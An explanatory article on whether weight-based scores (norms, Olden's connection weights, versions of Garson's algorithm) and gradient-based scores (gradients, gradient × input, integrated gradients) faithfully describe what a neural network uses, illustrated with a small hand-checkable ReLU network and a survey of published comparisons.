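# Faithfulness of weight-based and gradient-based feature attribution in neural networks, and the effect of aggregating across samples

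## What is a feature attribution, and when is it faithful?

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each input feature of a neural network, meant to measure how much each feature contributes to the output. A large network uses too many numbers for anyone to tell from them why it rejected a loan application or made a diagnosis, whereas a list of attribution scores is short enough to inspect. An analyst can compute the scores from the network's weights, which are the same for every example, or from its gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes in a particular example's features. The analyst can also use the scores for one example or combine them across many.

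An attribution is faithful when it matches what the network uses. This is hard to check because the same scores can be interpreted as several different claims about the network.

### Weights, hidden units and gradients

A network takes in a list of numbers, its features: x1, x2 and so on up to xd. In a loan model these might include income and existing debt. The features go to hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the total. A common activation function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves a positive number alone and turns a negative one into zero:

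ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, plus a bias of its own. Deeper networks have further layers of hidden units in between. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write such a network as one nested formula, which for a single hidden layer comes to

f(x) = W2 · ReLU(W1 · x + b1) + b2

Here W1 and W2 are tables of weights, and b1 and b2 are the biases. Training adjusts all of them until the outputs fit a set of examples, after which they stay fixed.

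The gradient of f at an input is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

In a ReLU network, the slopes depend on the input because different inputs activate different units. A unit with a negative total outputs zero and stays at zero under a small change to the input. Amoukou and Brunel (2026) explain in *Regional Explanations* that a ReLU network divides the input space into regions and follows a different linear rule in each. The coefficients change from region to region even though the weights stay the same, which causes much of the trouble with attributions.

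### What a score can mean

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attribution as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a prediction among the features. Wang and colleagues point out that each feature has an unknown score but there is only one prediction, so infinitely many solutions remain even if the scores must add up to the output. Every method therefore needs further assumptions. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean an identical ordering of the features. They trace many such disagreements to the methods' differing assumptions.

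The most basic difference between feature attributions is whether they measure sensitivity or contribution. Sensitivity is how fast the output changes as a feature changes. Contribution is how much of the output, relative to a reference input called the baseline, an attribution credits to a feature. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison of methods for geoscience, shows the difference with the function sin(x1) + cos(x2) at the point (0, 0), where the output is 1. The slope for x1 is cos(0) = 1 and the slope for x2 is −sin(0) = 0, so the output is sensitive only to x1. But sin(0) = 0 and cos(0) = 1, so all of the output comes from x2. Sensitivity and contribution also have different units. If a network predicts a price in dollars from a floor area in square metres, the sensitivity is in dollars per square metre and the contribution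 is in dollars.

A feature's contribution is defined only relative to a baseline. In the example, crediting x2 with 1 means comparing the output with zero, as if the cosine term were absent. If the baseline were the input (0, 0) itself, neither feature would receive any credit.

Confusing the two quantities causes practical problems. In a regression experiment in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), plain-gradient scores stayed close to one for every feature with a linear effect. The scores reflected the model's sensitivity but not how much each feature's value had moved the individual prediction.

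Many users ignore the size of the scores and look only at their order, or keep only the top few features. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, note that the same vector can serve as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a selected set of features. These claims differ in strength, since the scores can rank the features correctly even if every score is wrong.

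*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) distinguishes qualitative faithfulness, where the sign of a score matches the direction of the feature's effect, from quantitative faithfulness, where its magnitude matches the size of the effect. The paper considers a classifier with one feature x that flags values far from zero, as an anomaly detector might. Its output is the logistic function of x². As x rises from −0.5 to 1, the output falls from about 0.56 to 0.50 at x = 0, then rises to about 0.73. No single sign is right over the whole range, so a qualitatively faithful score can exist only locally. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) argues from experiments inside a language model that direction and size need separate tests.

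Finally, a user may want to know whether the network could do without a feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an exact condition. A feature can be discarded over a set of inputs if any two inputs in the set that agree on all the other features produce the same output. This is a much stronger property than a zero slope. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of irrelevance by scale: a feature may be irrelevant over the whole domain, in a neighbourhood of one input, or only in the sense that the slope at that input is zero. Under suitable smoothness conditions, each property implies the next but is not implied by it. For example, the anomaly detector has a zero slope at x = 0 although x is its only feature.

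Whichever of these questions a method answers, one score per feature cannot represent how features act together. Suppose the output is x1 · x2, the input is (1, 1), and removing a feature means setting it to zero. Removing x1, x2, or both lowers the output by 1. Each score must be 1 to match the single removals, but the scores then sum to 2 for the joint removal. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows that, for the methods it compares, the scores of the removed features sum to the change in output for subsets of every size only when the model behaves linearly.

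### Faithful, plausible, or true to the data

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, and later work has largely kept the distinction. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They warn of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it gives the judge a convincing reason to trust a prediction that was based on something else.

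Human approval cannot show that an explanation is faithful. People who need the explanation don't already understand the model, so they can judge only whether the explanation looks sensible. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task because they would trust the explanations that looked more sensible, even though every explanation would be false.

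An explanation can also be unfaithful if it comes from a simpler model that imitates the original model's outputs. Potyka and colleagues describe a credit model that has learned to give everyone in an ethnic group a low score. If most of the group's members in the data also have low incomes, a simple model based only on income may reproduce the outputs well. Its explanation would then attribute the low scores to income and leave out the credit model's ethnic bias.

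The distinction matters in US credit law. A lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation requires that they "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues read this as requiring faithfulness. Without it, a lender could give an innocuous reason for a refusal that was actually based on a protected characteristic.

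They also argue that the general requirement is incomplete. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, and it can be checked only once someone has specified what the explanation claims. A deeper dispute is whether the explanation must match the network's internal computation or its behaviour when inputs change. These standards differ because two networks with different weights can compute the same function. For example, doubling every weight and bias going into a ReLU unit and halving every weight coming out leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Behaviour is the better standard for a claim about which inputs drive a decision, since the applicant gets the same answer from either network. Someone who wants to edit the network, however, has reason to care about its internal computation.

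A feature can be relevant in the data even if the model doesn't use it. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but had no access to body mass index. They computed SHAP values, which measure a feature's average effect on the output when it is added to each possible subset of the other features. One variant, which breaks the links between features, gave body mass index no credit. The other, which fills in missing features according to their correlations in the data, gave it credit because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

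Chen and colleagues defend both variants for different purposes. The variant that follows the model suits a borrower who was refused a loan and needs to know how the bank's model reached that result. The variant that follows the data suits a biologist who uses a model only to find the genes behind a drug response. In Chen and colleagues' simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the variant that follows the data recovered more of the causal genes. Only the variant that follows the model, which assigned zero attribution to body mass index, is faithful in the sense used here.

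Raskutti and colleagues distinguish whether a function depends on a feature from the feature's statistical association, predictive value and causal effect. The first requires no data distribution, whereas the other three each involve facts outside the network. For example, if the outcome is 1 exactly when two fair coins land differently, each coin on its own is statistically independent of the outcome, but the function that computes the outcome depends on both.

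### From one example to the whole dataset

A local attribution gives scores for one example, and a global attribution gives one set of scores for the whole dataset. A subgroup attribution covers a chosen set of examples, such as patients over 65. *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) notes that one can treat a subgroup as a small population with its own global explanation, or as a collection of local explanations. Amoukou and Brunel group examples by their importance scores, looking for sets within which each feature's importance varies little.

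Combining many local scores into one requires an aggregation rule. The analyst might take the signed mean, which lets positive and negative scores cancel, or the mean of the absolute values, which prevents cancellation. Other options are the root mean square and the maximum. A weight-based score doesn't need this step because it is computed without examples.

People have good reasons to aggregate attributions across samples. An auditor checking whether a lending model relies on a protected attribute needs an answer about all applicants, not a separate explanation for each one. Engineers want to know which features they can stop collecting, and scientists want to make general claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list work in biology, geoscience, medicine, psychiatry, physics and chemistry that uses SHAP, and describe a growing practice of averaging absolute SHAP values over many data points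 and discarding the features with low averages.

Science is the most demanding use of attribution scores. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, separate three things that a global score may describe: one trained model, the learning procedure that produced it, or the process that generated the data. Faithfulness concerns the trained model, but a scientist usually wants to understand the data-generating process. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, hold that importance scores give insight into that process only under certain conditions. If a network has learned the wrong thing, an attribution can be perfectly faithful to the network and still be wrong about the process.

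Aggregation also affects faithfulness to the network itself. Jacovi and Goldberg propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary across inputs. A method can then be more faithful for some examples than for others, and an average over all examples mixes the more faithful attributions with the less faithful ones.

### A network small enough to check by hand

With a real network nobody knows the right answer in advance. The following one has three features and four hidden units, and its behaviour is plain from the formula:

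- h1 = ReLU(x1)
- h2 = ReLU(−x1)
- h3 = ReLU(x2)
- h4 = ReLU(x3 − 3)
- f = h1 + h2 + 0.5 · h3 + 4 · h4

The dataset consists of four samples.

| Sample | x1 | x2 | x3 | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |

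Together, the units h1 and h2 compute the absolute value of x1, which is why A and B have the same output. The feature x2 has a weak effect, and only when it is positive. The feature x3 has no effect up to 3 and a strong effect above that, so among the four samples it affects the output only for D. The features don't interact, so being limited to one score per feature is not a problem here.

The four samples alone are a poor guide to which features the network uses. Because x2 equals 1 in every sample, correlations in the data can't show that the network uses it. Feature x1 takes a different value in each sample, so a lookup table on x1 alone would reproduce all four outputs, including the one that depends most on x3.

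Reasonable methods will give different answers about which feature matters most to this network. One could argue for x1, because its size affects the output everywhere, or for x3, because it has by far the largest weight, although it does nothing in three samples out of four.

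## What do scores computed from the weights measure?

The best-known weight-based scores apply to networks with one hidden layer. Below, w(i, j) is the weight from feature i to hidden unit j, and v(j) is the weight from unit j to the output.

### Norms, connection weights and shares

The norm of a feature's first-layer weights is the simplest score. It is the length of the list of weights that leave the feature:

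norm(i) = √( w(i, 1)² + w(i, 2)² + … )

In the example network, feature x1 has the weights 1 and −1, so its norm is √2, or about 1.41. Features x2 and x3 each have a norm of 1. On a forum for SAS statistical software, the user rboire proposed a similar score that adds up absolute weights instead of squares. rboire argued that every feature connects to all the hidden units, so only the first-layer weights can distinguish one feature from another. The example network is a counterexample because x2 and x3 get the same score from their first-layer weights, even though the unit that x3 feeds has eight times the output weight of the unit that x2 feeds.

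Connection weights, which the ecologists Olden and Jackson proposed in 2002, include the second layer. The analyst multiplies the two weights along each path from the feature to the output, then adds the products and keeps their signs:

Olden(i) = w(i, 1) · v(1) + w(i, 2) · v(2) + …

This gives 1 · 1 + (−1) · 1 = 0 for x1, 0.5 for x2 and 4 for x3. Earlier work by Yoon and colleagues had already used a score built from the same signed products, according to Mak and Blanning's *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks* (1998). The method also extends to deeper networks by multiplying the weights along longer paths, according to *Variable importance using connection weights*, the manual page for the R package NeuralNetTools. The page warns against comparing scores from different models.

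Garson's algorithm, from a 1991 article by David Garson, produces shares that add up to 1. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, describe its common form, which takes three steps:

1. For each path, multiply the absolute weights: c(i, j) = |w(i, j)| · |v(j)|.
2. Within each hidden unit, divide each feature's product by the unit's total: r(i, j) = c(i, j) / (c(1, j) + c(2, j) + …).
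3. Add up each feature's r(i, j) over the hidden units, and divide by the sum for all features.

Each hidden unit in the example network takes input from only one feature, so that feature gets all of the unit's credit. Two units use x1, one uses x2 and one uses x3, so the features' shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

Garson's algorithm and the norm both rank x1 first, whereas Olden's score ranks x3 first and is zero for x1. The zero is wrong as a measure of how much the network uses x1, since raising x1 from 1 to 2 raises the output by 1. Yet Kingston and colleagues criticise Garson's algorithm because its absolute values prevent opposite paths from cancelling. They argue that a feature's importance should shrink if it raises the output through one unit and lowers it through another. That is correct when both units respond at the same time, but in the example network they never do, because h1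 responds only to positive x1 and h2 only to negative x1.

### Several formulas called Garson's

The common form has an odd property. The output weight v(j) appears in the numerator of step 2 and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

r(i, j) = |w(i, j)| / (|w(1, j)| + |w(2, j)| + …)

A hidden unit therefore counts fully even if its output weight is close to zero. Adding a fifth unit, ReLU(x2), to the example network with an output weight of 0.000001 changes the output for each of the four samples by one millionth. But the shares become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and x2 now ties with x1. If the output weight were exactly zero, step 2 would divide zero by zero.

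Most users get this form from software. The R code in NeuralNetTools' *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* multiplies by the output weight and then normalises within the hidden unit, which cancels that weight. *Prediction of Bonding Strength of Externally Bonded SRP Composites*, an engineering study, gives a formula without the output weight. The two methods produce the same shares, provided no output weight is zero.

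Other papers give formulas that really are different. Mak and Blanning first compute the feature's share of the weights entering a unit and then multiply that share by |v(j)|, so the output weight still affects the score. On the example network, this version gives shares of about 0.31, 0.08 and 0.62, which puts x3 first instead of x1. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses the same version. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, describe a sum of absolute path products with no normalisation inside the unit. *Modeling the relationship between residents' happiness and human settlement quality* uses another formula, based on the absolute and squared weights of a single layer.

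Later papers disagree about which version Garson published. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* lists the missing output weight as a drawback of the original algorithm and credits a modified version with adding it. Mak and Blanning, writing seven years after Garson, attribute the version with the output weight to Garson and remark on its emphasis on those weights. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021), in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting*, use the common form but note that the 1991 article is unavailable and refer readers to later papers for the details. Mak and Blanning's account is the oldest of these and probably the best guide. If it is right, a later restatement introduced the cancellation, possibly the 1995 modification by Goh that several authors mention.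 Secondhand accounts can't settle the question, and a published "Garson importance" is hard to interpret without its formula.

The choice of version also changes the numbers in trained networks. *Day32* (csiu, 2017) recalculated several scores from the published weights of a network with three features and four hidden units. The common Garson form gave shares of 57, 25 and 18 per cent, and Olden's score, rescaled to percentages, gave 69, 21 and 10. Mak and Blanning's version of Garson, applied to the same weights, gives 65, 23 and 12. The cancelled output weight therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the common Garson form and Olden's score for the top feature. All the methods rank the three features in the same order, but this network is an easy case because the product of the weights along every path is positive, so no terms cancel in Olden's score.

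### Where Olden's score is exact

Suppose the hidden units have no activation function and simply pass on their totals. The network is then

f(x) = v(1) · (w(1, 1) · x1 + w(2, 1) · x2 + … + b(1)) + v(2) · (w(1, 2) · x1 + w(2, 2) · x2 + … + b(2)) + … + c

where b(1), b(2) and c are biases. Collecting the terms that contain x1 gives x1 multiplied by w(1, 1) · v(1) + w(1, 2) · v(2) + …, which is Olden's score for x1. The slope of the output in x1 is the same number at every input. So in a linear network Olden's score equals the gradient exactly, and it is a faithful measure of sensitivity. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* makes use of this fact when it reads feature contributions directly from the coefficients of a network with linear activations.

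An activation function adds a factor to each path. If g is the activation function and z(j) is the total entering unit j, the slope of the output in feature i is

w(i, 1) · g′(z(1)) · v(1) + w(i, 2) · g′(z(2)) · v(2) + …

Here g′ is the slope of the activation function, and it depends on the input. For a ReLU unit it is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not. Olden's formula amounts to setting every g′ to 1, as if all the units were active at once. No input to the example network can activate both h1 and h2, since x1 would have to be positive for h1 and negative for h2.

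For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, Olden's score is still the sum of the gradients at two opposite inputs extremely far from the origin, provided that moving in that direction changes every hidden unit's total. The biases no longer matter at such distances, so each hidden unit is active at exactly one of the two inputs, and adding the gradients counts every unit once. In the example network, the gradient is (1, 0.5, 4) when all three features are huge and positive and (−1, 0, 0) when they are huge and negative, which gives a sum of (0, 0.5, 4). The score therefore summarises how the network behaves at two opposite extremes, where there may be no data.

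Biases show the same weakness more directly, because none of the weight formulas includes them. If the bias of h4 were changed from −3 to −300, x3 would have no effect on the output for any of the four samples, or for any input where x3 is below 300. The norm, Olden's score and the scores from every version of Garson's algorithm would stay the same.

In 1998, Mak and Blanning objected that existing scores left out the rate of change across the hidden layer. They proposed multiplying each path by the hidden unit's average slope over the training examples. For the S-shaped units they used, the slope is z(1 − z), where z is the unit's output. It never exceeds 0.25 and falls towards zero when the unit saturates, meaning its output is close to 0 or 1 and barely changes. The correction requires data, so the score is no longer purely weight-based, and it brings the method close to an averaged gradient.

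### Different weights for the same function

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the network's function unchanged, but it can change the scores. In the example network, suppose the weight entering h1 is multiplied by 10 and the weight leaving it is divided by 10. The unit still adds 0.1 · ReLU(10 · x1) = ReLU(x1) to the output, but the first-layer norm of x1 rises from √2 to √(10² + 1²) ≈ 10.05. An analyst comparing norms would conclude that x1 had become about seven times as important.

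| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x1 after rescaling h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-layer norm | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 10.05 |
| Olden | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Garson, common form | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Garson, Mak and Blanning's version | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.20 |

Rescaling does not change Olden's score, because the changes to the incoming and outgoing weights cancel in their product. It does not change the common form of Garson's algorithm either, because that form uses only the proportions within each unit. Mak and Blanning's version includes the output weight that the common form leaves out, but it does not rely only on those proportions, so rescaling changes its result. Dividing the incoming weight by 1,000 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 1,000 would raise x1's share in that version above 0.99. The unnormalised sum that Pizarroso and colleagues describe includes the output weight and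 is unaffected by rescaling.

One argument for still using norms is that training often includes a penalty on large weights, which removes the freedom to rescale. Among versions of h1 that compute the same function, the sum of squared weights is smallest when the incoming and outgoing weights have equal size. Norms from networks trained this way are less arbitrary, but they still ignore biases and depend on which of the equivalent networks training produced.

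Networks can also be rewritten in ways other than rescaling. For any x1 of −10 or more, the absolute value of x1 equals 2 · ReLU(x1) − ReLU(x1 + 10) + 10. A network that computed it this way would give the same output as the example network at and near all four samples, but Olden's score for x1 would be 2 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. In reply to rboire, a SAS employee said they don't recommend weight-based importance because completely different sets of weights can produce the same model.

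The size of a weight also depends on the unit of its feature. If a loan model takes income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, its weight on income must be 1,000 times larger to give the same output. Pizarroso and colleagues advise normalising the features before computing derivatives because derivatives depend on scale. Weights do too, so the features should also be normalised before scores are computed from the weights.

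### Tests against a known answer

*An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) is the most influential test of these scores. It used Monte Carlo simulation to generate data from defined relationships, because an earlier comparison in *Ecological Modelling* had used a real ecological dataset, and nobody knew the true importance of its variables. Each method's ranking of the features was then compared with the true ranking. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the features correctly; the others found only the top few or none. Garson's algorithm, the method ecologists used most, did worst.

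The result shows that connection weights can recover a ranking built into data. It is weaker evidence about faithfulness, because the test compared the scores with the simulated process rather than with the trained network. The test may also have favoured Olden's score, which performed best. If the simulated relationships were linear, a well-trained network would behave almost linearly on the data, and in a linear network Olden's score is the exact slope. The abstract describes the relationships as "defined (and consequently known)" but does not specify whether they were linear.

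Other successes have come from linear problems. R-bloggers' *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013) tested a Garson-style score modified to keep its signs. The author trained a network on 10,000 simulated observations of eight features, with a response that was a linear function of the features plus noise. The scores resembled the true coefficients. The author suggested repeating the exercise with quadratic terms and interactions, where the linear argument no longer supports the score.

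Kingston and colleagues generated a time series in which each value depended on the values one, four and nine steps earlier, with coefficients 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5. They used Olden and Jackson's procedure to decide which of 15 past values mattered. They trained a network, computed the connection weights, shuffled the targets to destroy any real relationship with the inputs, and retrained many times. They kept a feature only if its connection weight exceeded 95 per cent of those from the shuffled runs. Several rounds of pruning left only the three correct inputs and no hidden units, with connection weights of 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56 under the better of two training algorithms.

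An intermediate network from the same study had all 15 inputs and two hidden units. Its connection weights were about 3.5 for the values 12 and 13 steps back, which play no direct part in the process. Its error was 0.542, against 0.544 for the correct three-input network, and the two networks' outputs almost overlapped on a plot. Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship. But if its output really had slopes of 3.5 with respect to two irrelevant inputs, its predictions should have been visibly disturbed. Since they weren't, the large weights may have led into hidden units whose outputs barely changed over the data, so that the score was wrong about the network as well as about the process.

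Results from real datasets are harder to judge. Mak and Blanning trained a network on the judgements of 36 business students about whether a firm should launch a product. Three weight-based scores, including their own slope-corrected one, ranked the firm's market position first, while logistic regression, discriminant analysis and a decision-tree method ranked expected growth in demand first. The network may have learned something different from the other models, or the scores may have misdescribed it, and the comparison doesn't show which. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes found that Garson's and Olden's scores both picked the most recent week as the best predictor of radon levels in an underground laboratory. Two scores calculated from the same weights can easily share errors, so their agreement is only mild evidence that they are correct.

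de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, tested how much the scores change on retraining. They used 858 survey responses from bus passengers in Granada, who had rated 12 aspects of the service. They trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Under connection weights, a given aspect could have a relative importance anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on the network. Averaging over the 50 networks steadied the results: connection weights and three other methods then agreed that frequency, speed and information mattered most.

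The scores could be faithful despite this instability, because networks with similar accuracy can rely on different features, especially when the features are correlated, and faithful scores should reflect that difference. Scores based on derivatives, which do take the activation functions into account, varied even more in the same study. A transport planner may learn what the survey contains from scores averaged over many networks, but the average doesn't describe the one network that an organisation has put into use.

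The main argument for weight-based scores is convenience. An analyst can compute them from a saved network in one pass, without further training or access to the data, which may be private or lost. Pizarroso and colleagues, who prefer derivatives, concede that derivatives take longer to compute and that the time grows with the size of the network and the dataset. Some weight-based scores have also done well in comparisons. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) reports that Olden's method has outperformed Garson's in various simulations, and de Oña and Garrido's review mentions a 2007 study in which connection weights did as well as a method based on randomising the inputs. Olden's score is a sensible first check for a nearly linear network with normalised features, but an analyst can't determine from the weights alone whether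 the network is nearly linear on the data, because that depends on which inputs occur.

### Suppressor variables

Even an exact weight can mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Suppose one sensor records a signal mixed with noise, and another records only the noise:

- x1 = signal + noise
- x2 = noise

In this example, x1 is the signal plus the noise, x2 is the noise alone, and the target is the signal. The signal and noise are independent. The best linear model is f = x1 − x2, with weights 1 and −1, because subtracting the noise leaves the signal. If the signal is 3 and the noise is 2, then x1 is 5, x2 is 2 and the output is 3.

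Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable. By itself it carries no information about the target, yet its weight is as large in magnitude as x1's. The weight is faithful to the model, which does use x2. Setting x2 to zero in the example would change the output from 3 to 5. But the −1 doesn't describe how x2 relates to the signal, so it doesn't mean that the second sensor's reading falls when the signal rises. Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned neuroscientists about this mistake in 2014, because researchers were interpreting the weights of linear models as maps of where the brain produced a signal.

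Haufe and colleagues recommended converting the weights into a pattern that shows how each feature varies with the quantity the model extracts. For this model, the pattern is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2. It correctly locates the signal in the first sensor, but it is unfaithful to the model because it assigns zero to a feature the model needs. Using gradients instead of weights would not help the neuroscientist, because the slope in x2 is also −1. An engineer, by contrast, needs to know which features the model uses, because removing the second sensor based on its zero score in the pattern would put all the noise back into the predictions.

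## What do gradient-based scores measure for one example?

Unlike weight-based scores, gradient-based scores account for which hidden units are active on a particular example. Software runs the network on the example, then computes the gradient in a backward pass from the output to the features, multiplying weights and activation slopes. The methods below all build on this procedure but measure different things about the example.

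### The gradient and gradient × input

The plain gradient is the simplest score:

gradient(i) = ∂f/∂x(i), the slope of the output in feature i at the example

A gradient-based score for one example measures how sensitive the network's output is to each input feature. According to Wang and colleagues, Simonyan and colleagues introduced this score for image classifiers by treating the network as linear near one image. They took the absolute values of the gradient and kept the largest across the three colour channels for each pixel. An absolute value does not show whether a feature counts for or against the output.

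In sample D of the example network, x1 is −1, so h2 is active and h1 is not. Raising x1 slightly makes h2 smaller, which gives a slope of −1 in x1. The slope in x2 is 0.5. Since x3 is 4, above the threshold of 3, the slope in x3 is 4. The gradient is therefore (−1, 0.5, 4).

Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

gradient × input(i) = x(i) · ∂f/∂x(i)

Multiplying the gradient by the feature's value estimates the feature's contribution relative to zero, assuming that the slope is constant from zero to the example. This can rank features differently than the gradient alone. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* describes a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as 1.05 · x1 + 10 · x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, because an extra dollar there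 adds $10 to the final capital, compared with $1.05 for the first. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 and the second only $10,000. The paper calls the gradient a "local" score and the product a "global" one, although both can describe a single example.

For sample D, gradient × input is (1, 0.5, 16), which adds up to 17.5, but the output is 5.5. The excess comes from the bias of h4. The slope of 4 applies only once x3 has passed 3, but gradient × input applies it from zero, which adds 4 · 3 = 12. FullGrad, a method Sarpong and Commey describe, keeps gradient × input and adds the biases' contributions explicitly. The bias of h4 contributes −12, which brings the total back to 5.5.

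### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradient × input can also give too little credit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a network with one feature and one ReLU unit:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, even though the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation.

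Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the example x:

IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫ ∂f/∂x(i) dα, with the slope taken at x′ + α · (x − x′) and α running from 0 to 1

Integrated gradients measures how much each feature contributed to the change in output between the baseline and the example. In the saturated network, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line from the baseline to the example and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

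For sample D with a zero baseline, x3 moves from 0 to 4. The output's slope in x3 is 0 for the first three quarters of the line and 4 for the last quarter, so the average slope is 1 and the score is 1 × 4 = 4. The slopes in x1 and x2 don't change along the line. The scores are (1, 0.5, 4), which add up to the output of 5.5.

Integrated gradients scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), the change in output from x′ to x. This property is called completeness, and it follows from the chain rule. As the input moves along the line from x′ to x, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the slope times x(i) − x′(i). Adding up these changes along the line gives the total change in output, and each feature's part of that total is its integrated gradient.

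Completeness holds for any smooth path between the two inputs, but different paths can divide the total differently among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values. This symmetry is a good reason to prefer the straight line, but neither symmetry nor completeness guarantees faithfulness. For example, a rule that always credited the whole change to x1 would also be complete.

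Software approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with the change in output and adding steps if the two don't match. With ten equally spaced points ending at sample D, three have x3 above 3, so x3 gets 4.8 instead of 4 and the total is 6.3. With only one point, at the example itself, the formula becomes gradient × input.

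Here are the scores for all four samples, with zero as the baseline:

| Sample | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0) |
| B | 2.5 | (−1, 0.5, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0) | (2, 0.5, 0) |
| C | 1.5 | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0) |
| D | 5.5 | (−1, 0.5, 4) | (1, 0.5, 16) | (1, 0.5, 4) |

Samples A and B have opposite gradients in x1, although x1 contributes 2 to both outputs. A and C have the same gradient, although x1 contributes twice as much in A. Gradient × input and integrated gradients differ only in D, the one sample where a unit with a bias is active.

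### How the baseline changes the question

With sample A as the baseline instead of zero, the integrated gradients for D are (−1, 0, 4). They sum to 3, the difference between D's output and A's. The score for x1 is now negative because x1 is closer to zero in D than in A, which lowers the output by 1. The score for x2 is 0 because x2 has the same value in both samples, not because the network ignores it. Both sets of scores are correct, but the zero-baseline scores explain why D's output is 5.5 rather than 0, while these explain why it is 3 higher than A's.

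Sarpong and Commey show that the baseline can also change how much credit each feature gets for an interaction. For the function x1 · x2 at (1, 1), integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) give each feature one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), x2 gets all the credit because only x2 changes.

Some problems have an obvious baseline. For financial forecasting exercises, *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) uses the inputs to an earlier run as the baseline for a later one. The scores then attribute the change in the forecast to changes in the inputs.

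Usually the analyst has to choose the baseline input. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that gives an output near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image for an object classifier. The second condition matters because someone could alter a photograph of a microscope so that a network gives it a score of zero for "elephant", but attributions measured from that photograph would partly reflect the alterations. For text, they replace each word's vector with zeros. No real text corresponds to this input, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

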